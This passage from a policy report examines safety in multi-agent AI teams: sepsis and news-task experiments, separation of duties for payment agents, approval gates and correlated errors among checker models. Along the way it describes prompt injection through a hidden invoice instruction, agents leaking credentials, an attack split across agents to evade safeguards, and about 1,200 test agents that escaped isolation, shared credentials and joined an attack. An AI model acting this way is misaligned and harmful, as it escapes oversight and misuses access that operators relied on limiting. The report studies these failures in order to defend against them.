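Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology for the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. In a team of agents, each coder may finish its own module without running the whole program. A coder that does see that the program is missing patients may treat the problem as outside its task. Staying within its task is often sensible for a single coder, since an agent that freely rewrites others' work can also do harm.

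To measure the effect, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the logs and record, for each run, whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, whether any noticed that it was harming patients, and whether any tried to fix it. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups disappears once a regression accounts for an intermediate behaviour.

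Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than basic teams. The difference fell to 18.4 points when the regression controlled for testing, 16.8 when it also controlled for discovery of the harm, and 3.9 when it also controlled for attempts at a fix. Together, the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap. They also account for 76% of the gain from the safety lead, but only 6% of the gain from the safety document. The document probably works instead by making each coder more cautious within its own module, which would explain why the two remedies work better together.

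The analysis does not prove that these behaviours caused the difference. The researchers assigned the team arrangements at random, but the agents' behaviour determined which runs included a test or a fix. The model that read the logs also had each run's final score, which could have influenced its findings, although it had to quote evidence for each one.

The evidence for this explanation is much weaker on the news task, where the three behaviours account for only 16% of the gap between single agents and teams, and the effect is not statistically significant. Compared with the basic team, the lead alone raised the average safety score by 1.5 points, the document by 5.3, and the combination by 8.5. The single agent scored 12.4 points above the basic team.

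The news task is a strange test, though, because the agents can't meet either goal with a full list. They must recommend 50 articles, but only 45 in the set are true, so at least 10% of the list is misinformation, while the safety goal allows 5%. The 50 most popular articles have about 4.3 million views in total, and the business goal is 5 million.

On the consulting tasks, the equivalent of the safety lead was an ethics lead, an agent outside the normal chain of delegation with authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, adding the ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's, and adding a safety document as well raised it further. Opus 4.7 also showed some gaps between single agents and teams, and the other models showed smaller gaps.

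### Putting the requirement in writing

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Shenzhen University study of handoffs between agents, provides stronger evidence for written requirements. In one example, a reviewing agent correctly notes that a document needs security approval before anyone sends it outside the company. The handoff message describes the missing approval as a formality, and the next agent tries to send the document.

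The researchers replayed 64 weakened handoffs with the full requirement restored. The restored requirement stated that the action must stop, which condition was unmet, who could approve the action and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 0%. In a separate test, they left the handoffs weakened but told the receiving agent to check its authorisation before acting, and the rate fell to 1.6%.

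The 85.2% is a poor guide to ordinary work, because the tasks were synthetic and the receiving agent had instructions not to treat a caveat alone as a reason to stop. The size of the fall is more informative. The written requirement may have worked better here than in the sepsis task because it was a plain prohibition. The sepsis teams also knew their safety goal, but it conflicted with a budget. A rule requiring every team to have a safety document might therefore achieve more if the document had to state which goal takes priority.

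### Limits of the evidence

Nearly all the evidence on the safety lead comes from a few tasks with deliberately constructed conflicts. Most payments at a bank involve no such conflict, so the gaps are weak evidence of how often a real team would break a safety goal. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, because Anthropic's software for running agents was the easiest to use. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and its fellowship programme supported the research. The findings do not flatter the company, but outside researchers should test the remedy on other developers' models before anyone writes it into law.

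Results may differ between models. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested openly harmful requests on models from six developers. Delegation made most of the models more compliant, but Claude and Kimi less so. A remedy based on accountability helped one model and made another worse. Openly harmful requests are easier to recognise than bad trade-offs, which may be why Claude did well. Still, a structural rule could improve safety with one model and reduce it with another.

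Real incidents give some support to the general concern. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to teams. In one of its cases, a hacking group split an attack among several agents to get past their safeguards. That was deliberate misuse, whereas the teams in the consulting and software experiments had legitimate jobs.

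A mandatory safety lead could also conflict with separation of duties. In the sepsis team, the lead could change any other agent's work. If a bank gave one agent the same power over its payments, that agent could both prepare an order and approve it. The bank could instead let the lead see everything and stop any payment, but not create or alter one. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a lead with so little power, and attempts to fix the program accounted for much of the sepsis gap. The power to stop may be enough for payments, where staff can correct a rejected order, but it would be less useful when the agents themselves have to produce something safe.

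## Dividing authority among agents: roles, permissions and approval gates

A bank can divide authority over large payments so that no agent can complete one by itself. A safety lead, for example, might be able to stop a payment but not create one. This separation of duties is one of the easier structures to write into a rule, but with agents, how well it works depends largely on whether the limits are built into the payment system or only written in an agent's instructions.

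### One payment, step by step

Suppose a client asks the invented bank to pay a supplier's $1.2 million invoice. Each agent needs different permissions, and the most important permission is access to the network credential, the secret key that the payment network requires to accept an order.

| Agent | Can read | Can do | Network credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Client instructions and invoices | Create an order | No |
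| Checking | Orders, source documents and the register of payees | Record an approval or a rejection | No |
| Releasing | Orders and approvals | Send an approved order | Yes |

If the drafting agent gets one digit of the account number wrong, the checking agent finds that the number doesn't match the invoice or the register of payees, and records a rejection. The releasing agent finds no approval, so the order goes to a member of staff.

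A rule also has to cover what happens after a refusal. If the drafting agent could resubmit the order as often as it liked, the mistake might eventually get through. Suppose that the checking agent wrongly approves 2% of bad orders and that each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%.

In practice, attempts are not independent, because the same checker will often give the same answer about the same order. But a drafting agent could reword its explanation until one version worked, so a rejection should close the order. If the member of staff corrects the account number, that person becomes the drafter, and someone else must approve the new version. For the same reason, the checking agent should not be able to approve an order it has corrected.

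Engineers who let agents change computer systems face a similar choice. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends separate permissions for proposing a change and applying it (*The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Help Net Security, 2026). The agent can write the proposal, but the change goes through the same review as a person's would.

### Why instructions are not enough

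A developer could imitate this team by giving all three agents the same login and telling each one its role. This setup would probably work correctly in a demonstration. But in a prompt injection attack, an invoice might contain hidden text telling the drafting agent to pay a different account and release the money at once. The shared login would allow the agent to do this, so only the model's own judgement would prevent the payment.

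Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, warn against relying on prompts to limit what an agent does, because prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden". They want the software that carries out the agent's requests to enforce the limits. Help Net Security summarises their guidance in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026).

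Tests by Okta, which sells identity software, show how instructions and built-in caution can fail. SC Media's *Phishing the agent* reports that when Okta's researchers asked one agent to complete a form for a fictitious business, it entered all its stored passwords and keys into a visible field. Another agent gave the researchers an access token and only then warned that someone should revoke it. These are a vendor's examples and include no failure rate, but the case for withholding credentials doesn't depend on one, because an agent can't reveal or misuse a key it never had.

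Agents may also try to get around their limits without any attacker involved. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation set up an unauthorised channel. They found working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and told one another how to get in. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes an investigation by the research organisation METR, which found that around 700 of them joined an attack on the platform. Payment agents have much less reason to look for credentials than agents in a hacking test, but it would still be unwise to keep the network key in a shared folder and rely on telling the drafting agent not to open it.

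In 2026, the US standards institute NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, published voluntary guidance for AI developers called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It recommends controls that assume agents will often find and exploit mistakes in a system's set-up, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The guidance's examples of what can go wrong include unauthorised financial transactions.

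Giving the drafting and checking agents separate logins also lets the payment system verify that the approver is not the drafter. In an August 2026 post, NIST argued that each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. The post singled out financial transactions, where it must be possible to prove who did what.

### Structured handoffs

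Reid and colleagues recommend that the drafting agent pass on its work by filling in a form rather than writing a paragraph. They call this a structured handoff. The agents agree on the fields in advance, and software can check that each one is present and in the right format.

In their example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text, without specifying a departure airport or class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. A form with required fields for both details would have stopped the booking until the chatbot asked the contractor for them.

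At the bank, the fields would include the payee, account, amount and invoice number, and could include any unmet condition and who can waive it. Restoring that kind of information stopped the forbidden actions in the Shenzhen University experiment on weakened handoffs. A fixed field would also make it harder for an agent to restate a requirement as a passing remark.

However, an entry can fit a form and still be wrong, such as the number of somebody else's account in the account field. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

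### Permissions that can only narrow

Agents hand on authority as well as information. If the drafting agent launches a helper to read a long invoice, the helper needs access to that invoice and nothing else. Reid and colleagues recommend that authority narrow at every such step. If P(A) is the set of things agent A may do and A delegates to B, then

P(B) ⊆ P(A).

Without this condition, an agent that may not approve payments could launch another agent that may. Thakker applies a similar idea to an agent that works for a particular person. The agent may do only what both of them are allowed to do:

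P(effective) = P(person) ∩ P(agent).

For example, a clerk might have permission to draft payments of up to $5 million for any client, while the agent may draft payments of up to $2 million for corporate clients only. The agent's limits still apply when it works for the clerk. If it borrowed the clerk's login instead, it would have all of the clerk's access.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) would narrow permissions further by tying them to a purpose a person has declared. An agent launched to pay one invoice could not then use that permission to pay another.

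The system also needs a way to end permissions. Reid and colleagues describe helpers that keep running after the agent that launched them has stopped. They suggest time limits and a shutdown signal that passes down to every helper. If a manager withdraws a permission during a task, the system must interrupt the agents already working, because a check at the start of the task can't catch the change.

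Narrowing can undermine separation of duties. An orchestrator can delegate only the powers it holds, so if it gives one agent the power to draft payments and another the power to approve them, it must hold both powers and could complete a payment alone. A rule that only compared the two agents' permissions would miss this problem, because the orchestrator holds the excess authority. The bank could avoid the problem by having the payments department authorise the drafting agent and the risk department authorise the checking agent.

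### Gates that run on ordinary software

The releasing agent in this team has nothing to judge. It only has to find out whether an order has a valid approval, and a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, can do that more reliably than a language model. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to consider whether a task needs an autonomous agent at all, and this one does not. The bank's program could apply a rule such as:

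release = (account matches register) AND (amount matches invoice) AND (approver ≠ drafter) AND (approval is less than one hour old)

If any condition fails, the program does not move the money. Rittenhouse and Johnson call this default-deny, meaning the software refuses every action unless a rule permits it, and they consider it the most important pattern for securing agents. A persuasive message has no effect on the program, and an inspector can test it by submitting orders that break one condition at a time.

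However, the program can compare only what someone has already turned into data. It would miss an invoice that looks forged or a charge higher than any the supplier has made before. The checking agent is there to notice such things, and several checkers could vote. The gate ensures that no payment leaves without the checker's approval, but it can't ensure that the checker is right to approve it.

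### Evidence for each action

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, June 2026) proposes extending the gate to any irreversible action. It starts from how institutions treat doctors. Nobody supervises a doctor's reasoning, but a prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each from a separate source. Likewise, an agent could plan freely but have no authority to carry out the final act. The process has four steps.

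1. The agent declares the action it wants to take. A program called the governance hub gives the request a random identifier and lists the evidence required.
2. The agent collects the evidence from separate services. Each service checks one fact and signs the result with its own cryptographic key. The signature also covers the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks that every item is present, genuine, current and meant for this request. It then applies a fixed policy and refuses unless the policy permits the action.
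4. If it does, the hub carries out the action or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It records the decision in a log that reveals any later alteration.

The agent delivers the evidence but cannot forge it, because it does not hold the services' keys. It also cannot reuse evidence from an earlier request. In the paper's software example, an agent needs signed results from a test system, a code-review service and a security scanner to release new code. The policy requires passing tests that cover at least 80% of the code, two approvals, no unresolved comments and no serious vulnerabilities.

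For the $1.2 million payment, the payee register could attest to the account number, a screening service could attest that the payee is not under sanctions, and the checking agent could attest that the order matches the invoice. The declared request would have to include the payee, account and amount. Otherwise, the agent could collect evidence for one payment and make another.

This design also works with a single agent, so a regulator could require separate authorities without requiring a team of agents. The bank would then avoid the losses that come from dividing planning and reasoning.

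So far there is only a proof of concept, with no measurements of how many harmful actions it prevents or how much delay it adds. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several limits. The hub can verify that a service signed a statement, but not that the statement is true. A licence can lapse between the check and the action, although a short expiry time reduces that risk. Somebody still has to decide which actions need evidence and write correct policies for them. An agent could also break a harmful goal into steps that each satisfy the rules, just as a doctor can follow every procedure and still prescribe a drug for an improper purpose.

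### NIST's ten tenets

Several of these ideas now have official support in the United States. In October 2026, Booth and three co-authors published ten principles for NIST in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets treat every agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should become involved when the stakes rise, and the agent's actions should be recorded in a log it cannot alter.

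The tenets also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it tries to do. A language model can attempt almost anything, including actions that its instructions forbid. If the drafting agent tries to release a payment, the attempt should fail because the agent lacks permission, whatever reasoning led to it. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports that the joint guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends recording the actions that the system refuses. A bank could use those records to find an agent that repeatedly attempts forbidden actions before one succeeds.

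NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, and it plans demonstrations and a practice guide to close the gap. A law that made all ten tenets compulsory today would therefore require more than banks can currently buy. Reid and colleagues judge, however, that mature standards can already link each agent to an accountable owner.

Many organisations have not adopted even the available controls. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* cites a Kiteworks analysis in which 63% of organisations could not enforce limits on what agents use their access for, and 60% could not quickly terminate a misbehaving agent. Both companies sell products in this area, so the percentages may be too high.

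### Harmless permissions that combine

Separation can fail even when every individual permission looks reasonable. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a purchasing agent that runs under an existing account with broad permissions. During a routine to "fix" data, the agent changes suppliers' bank details, and the finance system automatically approves the changes.

The invented bank could have the same weakness. Suppose the drafting agent is also allowed to tidy up the register of payees. It changes a supplier's account number there, then drafts a payment to the new account. The checking agent finds that the order matches the register and approves it. The money goes to the wrong account, even though both agents stayed within their permissions. Checking orders against the register gives little protection unless the drafting agent is unable to change the register.

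A mandate would therefore have to forbid combinations of permissions, such as editing the register and drafting payments. With 40 permissions there are 780 pairs, and some dangerous combinations involve three or more permissions. Software that finds these conflicts already exists because companies need it for their human staff. Rittenhouse and Johnson name one combination that no agent should have: access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. A drafting agent that reads clients' invoices already has the first two.

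Permissions also accumulate after the initial review. Kovalsky, who works for a security vendor, calls this authority drift in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*. A developer connects an agent to one more tool, or grants broad access because it is quicker to set up, and nobody reviews the agent's combined permissions. His main example is a real incident from August 2025, when attackers stole access tokens from Drift, an AI sales agent, and used them to take data from more than 700 organisations.

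### Requests that only look authorised

An agent can also misuse its authority on behalf of another agent that has none. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy. Suppose the bank kept a language model as its releasing agent, and the drafting agent wrongly told it that the checker had approved an urgent order. The drafting agent might be under attack or have misread a log. The releasing agent could accept the claim and send the money. Reid and colleagues note that models generally do not learn in training to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

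The mistake can be hard to detect afterwards. In guidance published in May 2026 and quoted by Zuplo, six national cyber agencies warn that the logs in such a case look legitimate because a trusted identity carried out the action. Thakker recommends keeping the credential away from the agents by using a proxy, a separate program that adds the credential to outgoing requests. But the danger remains if the proxy adds it to every request, because the proxy then becomes the confused deputy.

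The releasing program should therefore look for the approval itself at the moment of release, in a record that only the checking agent can write, and ignore what other agents say about it. Reid and colleagues recommend a new check before every privileged action, especially after a delay or a retry, because the authority may have changed since the task began. Biometric Update reports that, in NIST's view, stopping a confused deputy requires applying several tenets together, including limited permissions and deterministic access decisions.

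### The limits of human approval

Rittenhouse and Johnson want a human checkpoint for every high-impact action, however confident the agent is. But people approve requests carelessly when asked too often. In its August post, NIST compared this to the way people accept repeated login prompts on their phones without reading them, according to the Japanese news report *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* from @IT. NIST added that relying too heavily on such approvals can weaken accountability. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, calls the problem "consent exhaustion" in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

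Reviewing every command that agents issue can require a large staff. Lebanon24 cites research by the security company BeyondTrust in which coding agents issued about 1.28 million commands in four weeks, from about 132,000 requests. At 30 seconds per command, reviewing one week's 320,000 commands would take about 2,700 hours, the full-time work of 67 people. Reviewing one command in a hundred would take only 27 hours, but software would have to select the commands that need review.

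Hayum, Egan and Withers observe in *Agent Security RFI* that people remained meaningfully involved when agents finished their tasks quickly. Long autonomous runs and exchanges between agents are becoming more common.

Large payments are much rarer than coding commands, so a bank could have a person review each one, but that person would struggle to stay attentive. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 orders a day that have passed the checking agent, and one in 1,000 of them is wrong. The reviewer would see a bad order about once every ten working days, after approving roughly 1,000 good ones. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers in this position come to trust the automated output, stop forming their own view and may eventually lose the skill to do so. Citibank's three approvers had far fewer decisions to make and still missed the error.

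Figures on how many requests people receive are easier to find than figures on how many bad ones they approve. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations measure the second by inserting known errors into the approval queue. If the bank added five false orders a day, it would have 100 results after 20 working days. A reviewer who caught 90 of them would have an estimated detection rate of 90%, give or take six percentage points. The program that releases orders would have to block the false ones, since some reviewers will approve them.

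Reid and colleagues also propose a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more people. They also propose leaving some decisions entirely to people so that people keep their skills. NIST mentions another option, a "flight plan" that a person approves in advance. For example, a client could agree a monthly list of payees and maximum amounts. Software would let matching payments through to the usual checks, and staff would see only the exceptions. Reviewers would have fewer orders to read, but a mistake in the plan would affect every payment made under it.

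## Redundant agents and independent checkers

If one checking agent misses too many bad orders, the bank could add more checkers and combine their answers by a rule, such as releasing an order only when two out of three approve it. Engineers call this redundancy and have long used it in machinery. It helps less when the checkers make the same mistakes, which language models seem to do quite often.

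### A majority of three

Suppose that each checker wrongly approves a bad order with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely. The majority is wrong when exactly two checkers are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or when all three are:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

With p = 0.05, this comes to 0.00725, so the majority lets through about 1 bad order in 138, compared with 1 in 20 for a single checker.

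The bank could be stricter and let any single checker block a payment. A bad order would then go through only if all three checkers mistakenly approved it, which has a probability of p³, or 0.0125%. However, if each checker also wrongly rejects 5% of good orders, the strict rule would block about 14% of them (1 − 0.95³), compared with 0.7% under majority voting. A mandate would therefore have to specify the voting rule as well as the number of checkers.

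Voting can also increase errors on hard cases. If a well-forged invoice fools each of three independent checkers 60% of the time, the majority approves it 65% of the time.

### Common-cause failure

The bank's checkers could easily fail together. They might run on the same model, follow the same incomplete instructions or read the same faulty entry in the register of payees. Common-cause failure is the failure of several supposedly independent parts for the same reason. A simple way to include it is to assume that a share β of each checker's failures hits all three at once, while the rest stay independent. The majority's failure rate is then about

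βp + 3q² − 2q³, where q = (1 − β)p.

With p = 0.05 and β = 0.3, shared failures contribute 0.015. Independent failures, with q = 0.035, add about 0.0036, for a total of about 0.019.

| Rule for releasing an order | Bad orders released if failures are independent | Bad orders released if 30% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| One checker approves | 5% | 5% |
| Two of three approve | 0.7% | 1.9% |
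| All three approve | 0.01% | 1.5% |

The shared failures make the majority rule fail 2.6 times as often and the strict rule about 120 times as often. Adding checkers hardly helps, because no number of them can bring the failure rate below βp. A majority of five would still release 1.5% of bad orders.

The panel is still much better than one checker. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) uses a measure called redundancy effectiveness, which is the improvement voting achieves as a fraction of the improvement expected if failures were independent. For the majority vote in this example, it is 73%. A regulator who assumed independence would expect about 7 bad payments from every 1,000 bad orders, but there would be 19.

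The β of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the formula is a simplification. It treats every shared failure as common to all three checkers, although a mistake that two of them share is enough to decide a vote. It also assumes that the checkers are equally reliable and that nobody miscounts the votes. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, use a fuller version in which the checkers can differ and the voting step fails with probability θ. If Φ is the probability that at least two checkers fail, the system's failure rate is

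θ + (1 − θ) × Φ.

A panel therefore cannot be more reliable than the step that combines its votes. If a language model read the three opinions and misreported the result 1% of the time, the failure rate in the example would rise from 1.9% to 2.8%. An ordinary program should count the approvals instead.

The bank could also spend the extra computing on one agent that thinks for longer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* compares this with voting for a ledger entry with a 5.5% failure rate and a correlation of 0.12 between samples from the model (both numbers are illustrative). Shared failures keep the vote's failure rate above about 0.7%. With enough samples, voting is more reliable if that floor is below the lowest failure rate one agent can reach by thinking longer.

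### Independently written programs

Software engineers had this argument about human programmers decades ago. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a vote decides the output. Calculations of its reliability assumed that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and ran all the programs on one million random test cases.

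The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

Some of the shared faults were ordinary misconceptions. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds its numbers. A common teacher can't explain the shared faults, because every one that Knight and Leveson first analysed appeared in programs from both universities.

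Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original conclusion was only that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works, and it applied to one problem.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of the million test cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

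Voting still removed about two-thirds of the failures. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three failed 131 times, and 68% of all possible groups never failed. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once.

Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Unclear instructions could mislead all of a bank's checking agents in the same way.

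### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often on their mistakes. So did accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

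*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models. Its measure of similarity adjusts for how often two accurate models agree because both are right. For example, two independent models with 90% accuracy would be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Even after this adjustment, the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, so voting among better models may help less than their accuracy suggests.

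These figures do not directly give a value for β. A payment checker can only approve or reject, so two checkers that are wrong about the same order always give the same answer. The bank needs to know how often both are wrong about the same order.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured something closer to this by asking GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, to judge which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs, the judges were right 92% of the time on average. Independent judges with that accuracy would produce a wrong majority about 1.8% of the time, but the actual majority was wrong 6.7% of the time. The simple formula would need a β of roughly 0.8 to match this result, partly because it does not account for mistakes that only two judges share. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the majority was less accurate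 than the average judge (68% against 71%).

The same study estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. If n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For the three judges on the first dataset, ρ was 0.56, so the panel carried about as much independent information as 1.4 judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families and got 2.2. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. (The effective number describes lost information and does not predict how accurate a vote will be.)

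A vote among several models may be no more accurate than the best of them. For 98.4% of the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but the majority was often wrong because the models that failed tended to choose the same wrong option. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read chemical hazard codes from saved web pages. The table compares the vote with the best single model in several tests.

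| Test | Models | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*) | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, first dataset (Kohli) | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| The same task, second dataset (Kohli) | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (Kohli) | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Substances with two or more hazard codes (Tunctürk and colleagues) | 3 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |

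This comparison is a little unfair to voting, because an organisation has to choose its model before it knows which will be best. Kohli's best model on the first dataset was Qwen3-32B, and on the second it was Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the chemical test, the other two models failed on 7 of 69 and 30 of 70 runs, so the vote gave good protection against having picked either of them. (That test covered only seven substances, each submitted ten times, so its precise rates mean little.)

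Most of these tasks also involve judgement or knowledge, and some have disputable answers. Comparing an account number with an invoice is simpler, and occasional slips in reading digits may well be more independent. The bank would have to measure this on its own orders.

A checker may also share the faults of the agent whose work it checks. Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

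### False consensus

Checkers that start with different opinions can still make the same mistake if they discuss the order. Reid and colleagues call this false consensus, in which agents agree on a wrong conclusion and reinforce it. Shared models and prompts are one cause. Another is conformity. Developers train models to be agreeable to users, which can also lead an agent to give way to its peers. Each agent that gives way makes the majority look stronger to the next one.

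Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debating agents, for example, agreed unanimously on wrong answers much more often after discussion. Reid and colleagues also cite a study by Zhu and others that found a strong relationship between an agent's confidence in its first answer and its later conformity.

The simplest control is blind voting, in which each agent answers before it sees the others' answers. The bank could enforce this with permissions that prevent each checker from reading any verdict on an order until it has recorded its own. Reid and colleagues also suggest prompting agents to reconsider their position and adding a "devil's advocate" that argues against the majority. These are harder to put into a rule, because an inspector can verify that a dissenting agent exists but would find it harder to judge whether its objections are any good.

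Blind voting does not prevent mistakes that checkers would make on their own. In experiments by Kohli and by Hossain and colleagues, the judges voted without discussion, but their errors were still strongly correlated.

### Requiring different models or suppliers

A law requiring each checker to come from a different supplier might achieve little, although an inspector could verify compliance from contracts. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. Using larger samples, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that sharing a company increased agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on the other.

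Products with different brand names may use the same model. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. A rule about suppliers would need to require them to disclose the underlying model, which some would probably resist.

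There are also few suppliers at the top of the market. The leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested came from four companies. If a law required three suppliers from that group, a bank would have four combinations to choose from, and if one company withdrew, every bank would have to use the same three. The suppliers would gain bargaining power, and one model's mistake could affect many banks on the same day.

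Organisations that choose their models freely still share many errors. In a hiring simulation by Kim, Garg and colleagues, 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms' interview decisions had been independent.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would widen the choice. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07, but the open-weight models were much less accurate. On the first dataset, the majority vote of a panel of six leading models and five open-weight ones was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok. On the safety dataset, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. A rule requiring a mixture could therefore raise or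 lower accuracy, depending on the task.

The direct cost of extra checkers would be small relative to large payments. Suppose the bank handles 100 such orders a day, one of which is bad, and each check costs $2. Two more checkers would cost $400 a day. With a 5% failure rate and a β of 0.3, they would stop about one additional bad payment every 32 days, at a cost of roughly $13,000 each. With a β of 0.8, they would stop about one every 103 days, at roughly $41,000 each. Either cost is low compared with a possible loss of $1 million, but requiring the extra checkers for small payments would be wasteful.

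The bank's larger burdens would probably be negotiating three contracts, sending clients' data to three companies, testing the panel again whenever one of them changed its model, and dealing with outages. If each supplier is unavailable 0.5% of the time, independently of the others, a rule requiring all three votes would block large payments for about 130 hours a year. If two matching votes were enough, outages would block them for less than an hour a year.

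Cost was once a serious objection to N-version programming, because writing N versions costs about N times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write. The bank could therefore have several agents write its release program separately, then test the versions against one another.

A better rule would require evidence that the checkers fail differently. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) argues that organisations must measure diversity, because counting different providers, prompts or tools does not establish it. The bank could test its checkers on 1,000 orders it knows are bad. If each checker misses 5%, two independent checkers would both miss only two or three orders, while with a β of 0.3 they would both miss about 16. A test of this size could expose a panel whose errors are strongly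 correlated, though it would need a realistic variety of bad orders.

Testing becomes impractical for very reliable systems. To show with 95% confidence that joint failures occur less than once in 100,000 orders, the bank would need about 300,000 test orders with no joint failures. Butler and Finelli made this kind of argument at NASA about software on which lives depend, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability such software needs.

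Different models will also fail together if they all rely on the same bad information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) gives corrupted search indexes and shared tools as examples. If the register of payees contains a false account number, three checkers from three companies could all approve a payment to it. A mandate could instead require one checker to confirm the account through a source that the others do not use, such as the supplier's bank. This check would work even if all three checkers ran on the same model.

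## How other industries are required to structure safety-critical systems

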